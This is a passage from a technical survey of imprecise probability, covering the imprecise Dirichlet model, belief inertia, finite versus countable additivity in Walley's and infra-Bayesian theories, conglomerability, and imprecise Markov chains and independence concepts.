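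$$\underline{P}(\text{heads})=\frac{k}{n+s},\qquad \overline{P}(\text{heads})=\frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

Before any data, the interval runs from 0 to 1. With *s* = 2 and 70% heads, it shrinks quickly:

| Tosses | Heads | Lower probability | Upper probability | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.583 | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.002 |

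The width is *s*/(*n* + *s*), however the tosses land. It measures only how much the priors' predictions for the next toss differ. After 1,000 tosses the interval is 0.002 wide, but sampling error still leaves the coin's true chance of heads uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction.

The same bounds apply to any number of categories, with *k* as the count for the category of interest, so merging or splitting the other categories doesn't change them. Contaminating the observed frequencies with ε = *s*/(*n* + *s*) also gives these bounds. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) extends the idea to quantities that aren't divided into categories. Its model is vacuous about the next observation at first and converges to the data, but it also needs a parameter chosen in advance.

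### What the choice of *s* commits you to

A larger *s* means slower learning. For 7 heads in 10 tosses, *s* = 1 gives [0.64, 0.73], while *s* = 2 gives [0.58, 0.75]. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) lists the values of *s* behind several standard priors for *d* categories: 0 for Haldane's, 1 for Perks's, *d*/2 for Jeffreys's and *d* for the uniform prior. Setting *s* = 2 therefore covers the predictions of all four priors when there are two categories, but not when there are ten. If one of ten categories accounts for 7 of 10 observations, the uniform prior gives it a probability of 8/20 = 0.4 on the next observation, below the lower bound of 0.58 for *s* = 2.

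Fixing *s* also commits you, before the first toss, to thinking the first two tosses are more likely to match than to differ. The upper probability that they differ is *s*/(2(*s* + 1)), or 1/3 when *s* = 2. So you are completely noncommittal about each toss, but give a probability of at least 2/3 to both landing the same way. That is why a single toss is so informative in this model. If it lands heads, the lower probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0 to 1/3.

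Learning with *s* = 2 can be too fast for safety work. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with failures that disable several components at once, concludes that it is too fast when a type of failure has never been observed. For example, after 20 observations without such a failure, its upper probability has already fallen to 2/22, or 9%.

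The paper also considers sets in which both *s* and *t* vary within limits. Suppose *t* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *s* is between 2 and 10. Five heads in ten tosses, which agrees with these priors, gives the interval [0.45, 0.55]. Ten heads in ten gives [0.70, 0.93]. The second interval is wider because the data conflict with the priors, and priors with a larger *s* move less toward the data. With a fixed *s*, the two intervals would be equally wide, so the width wouldn't reflect the conflict.

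Bradley suggests setting *s* by the agent's attitude to epistemic risk, meaning how willing it is to draw conclusions from limited data. For instance, if you want ten heads in ten tosses to give heads a lower probability of at least 0.8, then 10/(10 + *s*) must be at least 0.8, so *s* can be at most 2.5. People can choose this lower probability more easily than they can choose *s* directly, but the evidence doesn't show that 0.8 is the right figure.

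### Where learning stops

Suppose the prior probability of a hypothesis can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, and the evidence favours the hypothesis by a million to one. A prior of about one in a million gives a posterior of 1/2, and a prior of about one in a hundred million gives 0.01. Every posterior strictly between 0 and 1 comes from some prior in the set, so the interval of posteriors is still (0, 1). The same holds for any finite likelihood ratio. Gong and Meng state more generally that the generalized Bayes rule cannot update without prior information, however strong the data are.

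The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this even though it also starts with the interval (0, 1) for the next toss. Its most extreme priors put almost all their probability on the coin always landing the same way, which one toss can refute. For example, a head is impossible if the coin always lands tails, so seeing one gives an infinite likelihood ratio against that hypothesis. With *s* = 2 and *t* = 0.001, the probability of heads rises from 0.001 to 0.334 after one head.

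Piatti and colleagues show that this escape depends on observing the outcomes without error. Suppose you want to know how common a disease is, but can only observe the results of a test that is wrong 1% of the time, for ill and healthy people alike. A positive result is then possible even if nobody is ill. The prior with *t* = 0.001 moves to only 0.03 after one positive result, because under that prior the result is probably a false positive. With *t* at one in a million, it moves to about 0.00003. However many results you collect, some prior in the set barely moves, so the probability that the next person is ill still ranges from 0 to 1.

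Their theorem covers every near-ignorant set, not just Walley's. If the likelihood of the data is continuous and positive for all values of the chances, the set remains vacuous about everything it was vacuous about before the data. The size of the error rate doesn't matter as long as it isn't zero. With a single prior, by contrast, a tiny error rate has a tiny effect, and statisticians usually ignore it.

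For the imprecise Dirichlet model, they also give exact conditions for learning. The lower probability of illness rises above 0 only if you see a result that a healthy person could never produce. The upper probability falls below 1 only if you see a result that an ill person could never produce. A test with false negatives but no false positives can therefore raise the lower probability and can never reduce the upper one.

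Predicting test results instead of illness doesn't help much. If you ignore the errors when predicting the next result and then correct for them, you can get impossible probabilities. With 5% errors in both directions and no positives in 20 tests, the model's lower probability of a positive is 0, which converts to a probability of illness of −0.05/0.9, or about −0.06. Most users treat the test results as the truth. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify but acknowledge that it has worked in applications. They leave the conflict between theory and practice as an open problem.

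As a remedy, they suggest excluding priors too close to certainty. If *t* must be between 0.01 and 0.99, one positive result from the test with 1% errors moves the interval from [0.01, 0.99] to about [0.17, 0.99]. Learning works again, but the limits are arbitrary, and the set no longer satisfies the principles that motivated near-ignorance.

### Belief inertia and the replies

Philosophers call this failure to learn *belief inertia*. Some regard it as an objection to a reason James Joyce gives for using sets, which is that a rational agent should include every probability function its evidence allows. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* applies that view to a coin of unknown bias. If you include all priors over the bias, then after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, your probabilities for heads on the next toss still range from 0 to 1. Joyce accepts this result because,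 he says, if you know nothing about the coin, you also don't know how the tosses should change your opinion.

Vallinder replies that the problem extends beyond strange coins. Before you have any evidence, Joyce's principle seems to allow every probability for every proposition that could be true or false. Learning the objective chance of an event would narrow the range, but you would first need evidence about that chance, and the same problem applies there. So you would remain maximally uncertain about everything that your evidence doesn't logically settle. You could still make a few comparisons, such as judging four heads in a row more likely than five, but these are far too few for a theory of learning.

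Vallinder proves that excluding priors that start near 0 or 1 isn't enough to solve the problem. For example, if the prior probability of heads must be between 0.1 and 0.9, a prior that starts at 0.89 with the weight of 8,750 imaginary tosses is still at 0.85 after 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses. Heavier priors move even less. Vallinder then suggests keeping the ratio of the prior's two parameters (its imaginary heads and tails) within fixed limits, but this doesn't work either, because it restricts only where a prior starts and leaves its weight unlimited.

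Bradley identifies these heavy, "stubborn" priors as the real cause and caps their weight. This gives the same bounds as the imprecise Dirichlet model, and he adds that there is then no need to exclude extreme starting points. He is right when you see the tosses directly, but a result by Piatti and colleagues shows that this fails when the observations contain errors. In this setting, a set of priors can learn from noisy data only if both the starting points and the weights are limited.

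Another proposal changes the updating rule to discard any prior that gave the evidence a very low probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a possible solution that needs more work. But the result can depend on how the evidence arrives. Suppose the cutoff is 0.05 and a prior gives each of two independent observations a probability of 0.1. You keep the prior if you learn them one at a time, but discard it if you learn both at once, because their joint probability is 0.01. Vallinder also points out that the rule might discard every prior.

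*Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* argues that Henry Kyburg's system, which bases probabilities on known frequencies and uses conditioning only as a special case, avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances. Vallinder prefers two other options. One is to attach weights to the members of the set, since evidence could change the weights even if the set's range stayed the same. The other is to accept that the choice of the initial set is largely subjective.

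Bradley also accepts some subjectivity, but defends inertia for the fully vacuous prior. The vacuous set includes priors that expect tails after seeing heads, so an agent that can't rule them out has no basis for learning from tosses. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but in making it Bradley concedes Vallinder's main point, because an agent that learns has gone beyond what its evidence strictly supports. With a set of priors, the agent can assume less than it would with a single prior, and its extra assumptions are easier to see.

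### What an agent's prior has to exclude

An agent's designer must exclude some priors from the set, or data cannot change it. The choice of which priors to exclude also determines what the agent can learn. If the set gives a hypothesis probabilities from 0 to 0.05, evidence can raise or lower the upper bound, but no finite likelihood ratio can raise the lower bound above 0. A maximin agent with this set will never pay anything for a bet on the hypothesis, however much evidence supports it.

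Ruling out priors can also make learning faster. *Regularized e-processes* (Martin, 2025) uses a credal set to represent what the investigator already knows, and requires statistical tests to be reliable only for priors in that set. This is less demanding than requiring reliability for all priors, so the tests can reject wrong values with less data, but their guarantees then depend on the investigator's knowledge being correct.

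Very weak exclusions can be enough. In the trap bandit, the better-paying arm was worth pulling only if the probability of a risky world was below 4%. Suppose a maximin agent watches someone else pull that arm without a catastrophe, and conditions every prior on what it sees. If each pull in a risky world has a 1% chance of catastrophe, each safe pull multiplies the odds of a risky world by 0.99. If all the agent's priors put the probability of a risky world at 50% or less, it would be willing to pull the arm after seeing 317 safe pulls. With a limit of 99%, it would need only 774, but without a limit below 100%, no number of safe pulls would be enough. An infra-Bayesian agent can also exclude possibilities through its choice of hypotheses and their prior weights.

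## Working on infinite spaces: finite and countable additivity

Most of the examples so far have had only a few outcomes. An agent that never stops acting needs infinitely many, because each outcome is an infinite history of actions and observations. Walley's theory and infra-Bayesianism diverge on infinite spaces, because Walley assigns a lower expectation to every bounded gamble, while infra-Bayesian papers assign one only to continuous gambles. This choice determines which distributions each theory allows and which events you can condition on.

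### A minimum that no ordinary distribution reaches

Suppose you know only that the outcome is a positive integer. Your credal set should then contain the point mass on each positive integer, which is the distribution that gives that integer probability 1. A gamble that pays 1/*n* when the outcome is *n* has expectation 1/*n* under the point mass on *n*. These expectations get arbitrarily close to 0 as *n* grows, so the gamble's lower expectation is 0.

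No ordinary distribution on the positive integers gives the function 1/*n* an expectation of exactly 0. Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning the probabilities of an infinite sequence of disjoint events add up to the probability of their union. The probabilities of the positive integers therefore sum to 1, so some integer *n* has a positive probability *p*(*n*), and the expectation is at least *p*(*n*)/*n*, which is greater than 0.

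One way to reach the minimum is to require additivity only for finitely many events at a time. A *finitely additive* distribution can give each integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1. The outcome then exceeds any given *N* with probability 1, so the gamble's expectation is at most 1/*N* for every *N*, and is therefore 0. Alternatively, you can add an outcome ∞ at which the gamble pays 0. The point mass at ∞ is countably additive and also gives the gamble an expectation of 0. Walley's theory uses finitely additive distributions, and infra-Bayesian theory uses spaces that already contain points like ∞.

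### Why Walley's closed sets are compact

As Miranda explains, a linear prevision on all bounded gambles is the expectation under a finitely additive probability. On an infinite space, "closed" in the lower envelope theorem means closed in the *weak-\* topology*, where two linear previsions are close if they give nearly the same expectations to a chosen finite list of gambles. By the Banach-Alaoglu theorem, these closed sets are *compact*, so for every gamble, some member of the set attains the lowest expectation.

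The proof treats a linear prevision as a list of numbers, one for each gamble *f*, each between the infimum and supremum of *f*. Any product of closed bounded intervals, even an infinite one, is compact. Additivity is a collection of equations that each involve only three numbers in the list, so it is preserved under limits. The set of linear previsions is therefore a closed subset of a compact set, and so is compact. The argument works for any set of outcomes.

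However, nobody can write down the extra distributions explicitly. The point masses on 1, 2, 3 and so on don't converge in this topology, because the expected value of a bet on "even" alternates between 0 and 1. They only accumulate around finitely additive distributions, some of which assign probability 1 to the even numbers and others to the odd numbers. Proving that these distributions exist requires a form of the axiom of choice.

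Finitely additive probabilities can still be useful. Suppose you must choose a positive integer *n* and then lose 1/*n*. You can always do better by choosing a larger integer, and every countably additive way of randomising can also be improved. A finitely additive randomisation can have an expected loss of 0, which is the lowest possible. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* proves more generally that, if losses are bounded below and finite additivity is allowed, there is always a smallest set of decision rules that contains an improvement on every rule outside it, and that each rule in the set is optimal for some prior.

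### Continuous gambles on a compact space

The original infra-Bayesian theory assumes a compact metric space, where any two outcomes have a distance and every sequence has a subsequence that converges to some outcome in the space. The positive integers with ∞ form such a space if the distance between *m* and *n* is |1/*m* − 1/*n*|, with 1/∞ = 0. A gamble on this space is continuous if its payoff at *n* approaches its payoff at ∞ as *n* grows. If the agent has finitely many actions and observations, infinite histories also form a compact metric space, in which two histories are close when they agree for a long time from the start.

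The Riesz representation theorem then supplies countable additivity. On a compact metric space, every linear prevision on the continuous gambles is the expectation under exactly one countably additive probability. *Measures and all that* (2014) states the theorem as a one-to-one correspondence between positive linear functionals and finite measures. *Continuous integration logic* (2019) gives the main step of a short proof:

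1. Take a sequence of continuous gambles that decreases to 0 at every outcome.
2. By Dini's theorem, the largest payoff also goes to 0, because the space is compact.
3. The expectations therefore go to 0 as well.

By the Daniell-Stone theorem, a linear prevision with this property comes from a unique countably additive probability.

Bets that pay 1 if the outcome is at least *N*, and 0 otherwise, show why compactness matters. On the integers alone, these bets decrease to 0 at every outcome as *N* grows, but a finitely additive distribution that gives each integer probability 0 values them all at 1. Once you add ∞ as an outcome, each bet must pay 1 there to be continuous, so the bets no longer decrease to 0 at every outcome.

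Pricing fewer gambles also merges distributions that Walley would distinguish:

| Gamble | Value if every single integer has probability 0 | Value under the point mass at ∞ | Continuous with ∞ added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*n*, and 0 at ∞ | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Bet on "at least 5", which pays 1 at ∞ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Bet on "even", which pays 0 at ∞ | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | No |
| Bet on "some integer", which pays 0 at ∞ | 1 | 0 | No |

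The last row matters for the earlier result that closing a set of distributions leaves its lower expectations unchanged. On an infinite space, that result holds only for continuous gambles. For example, every point mass on an integer gives the event "some integer" probability 1, but closing the set of these point masses adds the point mass at ∞, which lowers the event's lower probability to 0.

### Weak convergence and total variation

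Whether a set of distributions is closed depends on what counts as convergence. Infra-Bayesian theory uses *weak convergence*, under which distributions converge if the expectation of every bounded continuous gamble converges. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge weakly to the point mass at 1. The gamble that pays *x*² has expectations of 0.81, 0.980, 0.998 and so on, which approach its payoff at 1, and the same is true of every other continuous gamble.

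The point masses don't converge in *total variation*, which measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The event "exactly 1" has probability 0 under every point mass in the sequence and probability 1 under the limit, so each point mass is at distance 1 from the limit. Any two members of the sequence are also at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence converges and the set of all distributions is not compact under this distance.

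Weak convergence suits a learner whose hypotheses are only approximately right. Suppose one machine outputs 0 forever and another outputs 0 a million times and then 1 forever. Their total variation distance is 1, but they are very close in the weak topology, and an agent that heavily discounts distant rewards would lose almost nothing by confusing them.

### Which events you can condition on

The infra-Bayesian update conditions on an event by combining one gamble inside the event with another outside it, and the combined gamble must be continuous. This holds for every pair of continuous gambles only if the event is both open and closed, meaning that no outcome on one side is a limit of outcomes on the other. With ∞ added to the integers, "exactly 3" and "at least 5" meet this condition, but "even" and "exactly ∞" do not.

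A finite history always meets this condition. If two infinite histories agree on a long enough initial part, either both begin with the observed sequence or neither does. An agent with finitely many actions and observations can therefore condition on anything it sees.

For a quantity on a continuous scale, you can update on a graded event instead. The indicator of "the temperature is at least 20 degrees" jumps from 0 to 1 at 20, so you can't update on it, but you can update on an alarm whose probability of sounding rises continuously from 0 at 19.9 degrees to 1 at 20.1. Real sensors often behave like this, so the restriction matters little in practice.

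### Conglomerability

An expectation is *conglomerable* if it always lies between its lowest and highest conditional values. De Finetti found in 1930 that expectations under finitely additive probabilities can violate this when you condition on an infinite partition. Pelessoni and Vicig reconstruct one of his examples, in which a positive integer is picked at random and is odd with probability 1/2. The positive integers can be divided into the groups {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. The probability of "odd" is 1/3 given any of these groups. You therefore value a bet on "odd" at 1/2 now, even though you know you will value it at 1/3 once you learn the group, whichever group it is.

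Suppose you buy the bet for 0.48. For every group, you also agree to sell it for 0.35 if the number is in that group. Exactly one of these sales goes ahead, so you lose 0.13 whatever happens. Walley counts this as a sure loss, but Williams allows only finite combinations of deals. Any finite number of sales leaves out some odd numbers, and if one of those comes up, you gain 0.52. Williams, like de Finetti, therefore accepts the prices.

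Walley could also accept the price of 1/2 if you gave up the conditional prices. Each group has probability 0, so the unconditional prices don't determine the conditional ones, which could be vacuous. This isn't possible when the groups have positive probability, because Bayes' rule then determines the conditional prices. For example, group *k* could contain the *k*-th odd number and all the numbers divisible by 2<sup>*k*</sup> but not by 2<sup>*k*+1</sup>. If these sets of even numbers have their natural frequencies, group *k* has probability 1/2<sup>*k*+1</sup>, all of it on even numbers. The conditional probability of "odd" is then 0 in every group, although its overall probability is 1/2. The group probabilities sum to only 1/2, and according to Miranda, a linear prevision on all gambles that takes infinitely many values is conglomerable for every partition exactly when the probabilities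 in every countable partition sum to 1.

Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Conglomerable coherence*, describe an argument for requiring conglomerability, as Walley does. If you commit now to using your conditional prices as your future prices, your present and future behaviour can conflict unless the prices are conglomerable. But they show that Walley's own conditions miss some consequences of conglomerability.

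Miranda's survey illustrates the problem with two unknown numbers, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. You would pay 1 to receive *x* and, whatever *x* turns out to be, 1 to receive *y*. A gamble pays 0 if *x* and *y* both equal 1 − 1/*n* for the same *n*, and 1 otherwise. If *x* = 1 − 1/*n*, buying *n* units of *y* at 1 each loses 1 when *y* = 1 − 1/*n* and never gains. Since you accept that purchase, you must also accept paying 1 for the gamble, which loses no more whatever *y* is. The gamble is worth 1 given every *x*, so conglomerability requires an overall price of 1. Walley's natural extension gives it a price of 0, because the required stake *n* has no upper limit and the formula allows only bounded gambles.

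Miranda and Zaffalon therefore propose a new theory for cases that need conglomerability, and recommend Williams's theory for the rest. Walley's coherence agrees with the new theory when every conditioning event has positive lower probability, or when each partition refines the one before. Requiring full conglomerability makes some constructions unavailable. For example, *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* shows that the least committal way to combine two independent models always exists under Williams's condition but may not exist under Walley's.

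*Imprecise probability trees* (2008) suggests, as a compromise, requiring conglomerability only for partitions you intend to condition on. This is a sensible rule for a learning agent, whose successive observations produce finer and finer partitions. Infra-Bayesian agents on compact spaces avoid the dispute because they use countably additive distributions. Under such a distribution, the overall expectation is a weighted average of the conditional ones over any countable partition. So if a gamble's lower expectation is at least 0 given each group in the partition, its overall lower expectation is also at least 0.

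### Beyond compact spaces

Kosoy and Appel later extended infradistributions to *Polish spaces*, which include the integers and the real line. A Polish space can be given a distance under which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges, and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. On the integers without ∞, every gamble is continuous, so distributions that are only finitely additive are possible again unless a further condition excludes them.

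Jakubowski (2026), in *The Riesz representation in submetric spaces and its probabilistic aspects*, explains where finitely additive probabilities come from. You can embed a space like the integers in a larger compact space, its Stone-Čech compactification, to which every bounded continuous gamble extends. The Riesz theorem gives a countably additive measure there, but restricting it to the original space may leave only finite additivity. For the integers, the larger space has a huge number of points at infinity instead of one, enough that a bet on the integer being even has a definite payoff at each. Walley's finitely additive distributions on the integers correspond to the countably additive distributions on this larger space.

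The infra-Bayesian condition is *compact almost-support*. For every ε > 0, there must be a compact set such that changing a gamble's payoffs outside it by at most 1 changes the gamble's value by at most ε. On the integers, compact sets are finite. The vacuous credal set, which represents complete ignorance about a positive integer, fails this condition. If a gamble pays 0 everywhere, lowering its payoffs to −1 beyond any *N* lowers its value from 0 to −1. The vacuous credal set is therefore not an infradistribution on the integers.

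You can still express that ignorance by adding ∞ to the space. Otherwise you have to limit the probability of large numbers, for instance by requiring the probability of exceeding *N* to be at most 1/*N* for every *N*. The gamble 1/*n* then has a lower expectation of 2 − π²/6, or about 0.36. An ordinary distribution attains this value by giving each *n* ≥ 2 the probability 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

Jakubowski proves a related result for single distributions. A linear prevision *E* on bounded continuous gambles comes from a countably additive probability that lies almost entirely within compact sets exactly when

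$$|E(f)|\le \sup_x |f(x)|\,v(x)$$

for some bounded function *v* that is at least ε only on a compact set, for every ε > 0. On the integers, *v*(*n*) must go to 0, so the value of a bet on "at least *N*" must go to 0 as well. The theorem also covers many spaces whose topology doesn't come from a metric.

### Peng's nonlinear expectations

Shige Peng's theory of nonlinear expectations uses upper expectations, so its signs are the reverse of the ones here. His *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* (2010) represents *G-expectation*, a model of random motion with uncertain volatility, by a weakly compact family of countably additive probabilities. *Conditional nonlinear expectations* (2016) credits Gustave Choquet with the general nonlinear version of the Daniell-Stone theorem, which gives a convex, weakly compact set of probabilities on a Polish space.

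The important condition is *continuity from above*, which requires that if gambles decrease to 0 at every outcome, their upper expectations also go to 0. The vacuous credal set on the integers fails this condition too, because a bet that the outcome is at least *N* has upper expectation 1 for every *N*.

Unlike the infra-Bayesian theory, this approach also assigns expectations to discontinuous gambles. *Kolmogorov type and general extension results for nonlinear expectations* (2015) proves that a convex expectation that is continuous from above on a suitable starting class of gambles has exactly one extension with specified continuity properties to all bounded measurable gambles. For example, if ∞ is added to the integers, the continuous bets on "at least *N*" decrease to the discontinuous bet on "exactly ∞" as *N* grows. Under the vacuous set, each bet on "at least *N*" has an upper expectation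 of 1, so "exactly ∞" gets an upper probability of 1. *Sublinear expectations for countable-state uncertain processes* (2023) also includes gambles that are unbounded on one side, such as the waiting time until an event.

Kosoy and Appel considered defining their functionals on all bounded measurable gambles but decided against it, because their duality between functionals and sets would then require finitely additive measures. Peng avoids such measures by adding continuity conditions to the functional.

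### Computing with partial descriptions

A computer can handle only finite approximations to an infinite space. Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, describe an event by two disjoint open sets, one of outcomes known to be in the event and one of outcomes known to be outside it. If these sets are *U* and *V*, a credal set *K* gives the event the probability interval

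$$\Big[\min_{p\in K}p(U),\ 1-\min_{p\in K}p(V)\Big].$$

With ∞ added to the integers, *U* can be the even numbers and *V* the odd numbers. The point mass at 4 gives "even" the interval [1, 1], while the point mass at ∞ gives it [0, 1], because ∞ is in neither set. We can therefore use "even" without deciding arbitrarily whether ∞ is even.

The map from credal sets and events to intervals is *Scott continuous*, so better approximations never widen the interval, and the successive intervals converge to the correct one. On a compact metric space, a program can enclose a credal set in a polytope with finitely many vertices and take the minimums over those vertices. The resulting interval always contains the correct one and tightens as the polytope shrinks towards the credal set.

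Edalat and colleagues extend this to conditional probabilities. In one example, a quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A sensor always reads "high" when the quantity is above 0.6, never when it is between 0.1 and 0.6, and may or may not when it is below 0.1. The quantity is certainly critical between 0.8 and 0.85, and certainly not critical below 0.7 or above 0.95. Their formula gives a lower bound of 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.7 on the probability that the quantity is critical given a high reading. The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound could be tightened to 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, which is the probability when high readings occur only above 0.6 and everything from 0.7 to 0.95 is critical.

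These results show that finite calculations can approximate the answers, but they don't bound how long the calculations take. Edalat and colleagues leave algorithms for networks of imprecise variables and for sequences of decisions to future work.

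## Chaining imprecise models: Markov chains, networks and decision processes

Writing down a credal set over whole histories is hard. It is easier to specify a local credal set for what happens next in each situation, then combine these local sets into a model of the whole process. There are several ways to combine them, and different ways can give different lower expectations from the same local sets.

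### A two-state Markov chain

In a *Markov chain*, a system moves between states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. An *imprecise Markov chain* replaces those probabilities with a credal set for each current state. Suppose a machine is either working (state *a*) or broken (state *b*). A working machine still works at the next step with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and a broken one works again with probability between 0.2 and 0.4.

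The *lower transition operator* $\underline{T}$ turns a gamble on the next state into a gamble on the current one:

$$\underline{T}f(a)=\min_{0.7\le p\le 0.9}\,[\,p f(a)+(1-p)f(b)\,],\qquad \underline{T}f(b)=\min_{0.2\le q\le 0.4}\,[\,q f(a)+(1-q)f(b)\,].$$

A bet that the machine works is the gamble (1, 0). Applying the operator once gives (0.7, 0.2), the lower probabilities of working one step from now. Applying it again gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55 from *a* and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 from *b*. The upper bounds come from taking maximums instead:

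| Steps ahead | Lower, from *a* | Lower, from *b* | Upper, from *a* | Upper, from *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.300 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.350 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.375 | 0.813 | 0.750 |
| Long run | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The gap between the bounds for the two starting states halves at each step, so the starting state doesn't matter in the long run. The long-run lower bound solves *x* = 0.7*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*), which gives 0.4, and the upper bound solves *x* = 0.9*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*), which gives 0.8.

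*Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) proves that this recursion gives exact bounds. It uses upper expectations, while *A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) uses the lower operator, as here. Over four steps from a known state, the recursion needs only eight minimisations. The next move is uncertain in 15 situations, so choosing an endpoint of the interval in each one would give 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 combinations to check. The recursion has to handle gambles and not just events, because (0.7, 0.2) is no longer a bet on an event.

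De Cooman and colleagues also prove that the bounds converge to limits that don't depend on where the chain starts, if two conditions hold. First, there must be a group of states that the chain can reach from every state at every sufficiently late time, under some of the allowed probabilities. Second, from any state outside this group, the lower probability of entering it must become positive after some number of steps.

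The limits can be uninformative, though. In one of their examples, a system alternates between two states, except that at each step a fraction ε of the probability may go to either state. However small ε is, the long-run probability of each state can be anything from 0 to 1. For example, the system is almost certain to be in *a* at a given distant time if it stays put with probability ε whenever strict alternation would lead to the other state at that time, and otherwise always alternates.

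The share of time spent in *a* is much less uncertain. With ε = 0.01, its expected value stays between about 0.4975 and 0.5025, because slips are rare and each adds only one extra step. For this reason, T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, recommend bounding such averages directly.

### If the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed

The recursion lets the probabilities change from step to step. You might instead believe that the machine has a fixed but unknown *p* and *q*. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) distinguishes three readings: the transition matrix is fixed, it can vary with time, or the probabilities can depend on the whole history. Each reading allows more processes than the one before.

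Fixing the matrix leaves the machine's long-run bounds unchanged. The long-run probability of working is *q*/(*q* + 1 − *p*), which ranges from 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But the values of bets on more than one step can change. One example is a bet that a working machine works for one more step and then breaks. If the probabilities can vary between steps, the bet's lower expectation is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, with *p* = 0.7 at the first step and *p* = 0.9 at the second. With a fixed *p*, its expectation is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at least 0.09.

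Bounds for a single time can also differ between readings. T'Joens and De Bock consider a chain that always moves from *b* to *a* but can do anything from *a*. If the transition probabilities may change between moves, a chain that starts in *b* can be certain to be back there after three moves, by going to *a*, staying there once and then leaving. With a fixed probability *p* of staying in *a*, the chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. They know of no similar recursion for a fixed matrix. However, they prove that the long-run bounds on time averages are the same under all three readings whenever those bounds exist and don't depend on the starting state.

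If the matrix is fixed, you can also learn it from data. If the machine has kept working in 900 of 1,000 opportunities, a fixed *p* is probably close to 0.9. If *p* can change arbitrarily within its interval, the record doesn't narrow the interval for the next step, which is still [0.7, 0.9].

### Imprecise probability trees

A chain is a special case of a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is a possible next event. *Imprecise probability trees* attaches a lower expectation to each node and derives the lower expectation of any gamble on complete paths. Let *U* be a set of nodes such that every path goes through exactly one of them. The *law of iterated lower expectations* is

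$$\underline{E}(f)=\underline{E}\big(\underline{E}(f\mid U)\big).$$

You first value the gamble at each node in *U*, then treat those values as payoffs. Suppose you flip a coin up to three times, stopping at the first tails, and the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 on each flip. A bet on three heads is worth 0.4 after two heads, 0.16 after one, and 0.064 at the start.

De Cooman and Hermans prove that these values are the natural extension of the local prices, so no bettor who accepts the local prices has to pay more. They also match the prices in Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability, which defines an upper price as the smallest starting capital that guarantees the payoff. For a payoff of 1 on three heads, that capital is 0.6³ = 0.216. A gambler who stakes everything on heads at a price of 0.6 on each toss goes from 0.216 to 0.36, then 0.6, then 1.

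The law can fail for a credal set that doesn't come from a tree. In the boxer example, a bet on heads was worth 0.5 before the news and 0 after either answer, so the iterated value is 0 instead of 0.5. Valuing each node separately drops the constraint that the two posteriors, *x* and 1 − *x*, sum to 1.

A credal set is *rectangular* for a sequence of observations if it has no such connections. You can take the probabilities of the first observation from one member, and the conditional probabilities after each possible observation from any other members, and the result is still in the set. The credal set for the three-colour urn is not rectangular. "Not yellow" has a probability as low as 1/3, and red given "not yellow" has a probability as low as 1/3, but no composition of the urn gives both. A rectangular set must include the combination, which is why restoring dynamic consistency for the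 urn allowed the probability of red to fall to 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

### Kinds of independence

Joining models of two separate variables raises the same question as joining successive steps. Suppose two coins each have a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and neither result tells you anything about the other coin. Cozman, in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, reviews about a dozen ways to make this precise. The main ones are:

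- *Strong independence* takes every product of a distribution for the first coin and one for the second, and then the convex hull.
- *Epistemic irrelevance* of the first coin to the second requires only that your credal set for the second coin stays the same after you see the first.
- *Epistemic independence* requires irrelevance in both directions.

Consider two bets. One pays 1 if the coins match. The other is cancelled unless the second coin lands tails, in which case you win 3 if the first coin is also tails and lose 2 if it is heads. Taking the largest set that each assumption allows, the lower expectations are:

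| Assumption | Bet on a match | Bet cancelled on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Strong independence | 0.48 | 0 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.40 | 0 |
| First coin irrelevant to second | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| Second coin irrelevant to first | 0.40 | 0 |

Under strong independence, a match is least likely when one coin has probability 0.4 of heads and the other 0.6, which gives 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. If the first coin is only irrelevant to the second, the second coin's probability of heads can be 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Both values are in the interval, and your credal set for the second coin is the same whichever way the first lands. The coins then match with probability 0.4.

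The last column shows that irrelevance is not symmetric. In the set that gives −0.24, the first coin's probability of heads can be as high as 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, once you know the second landed tails, so the second coin is relevant to the first.

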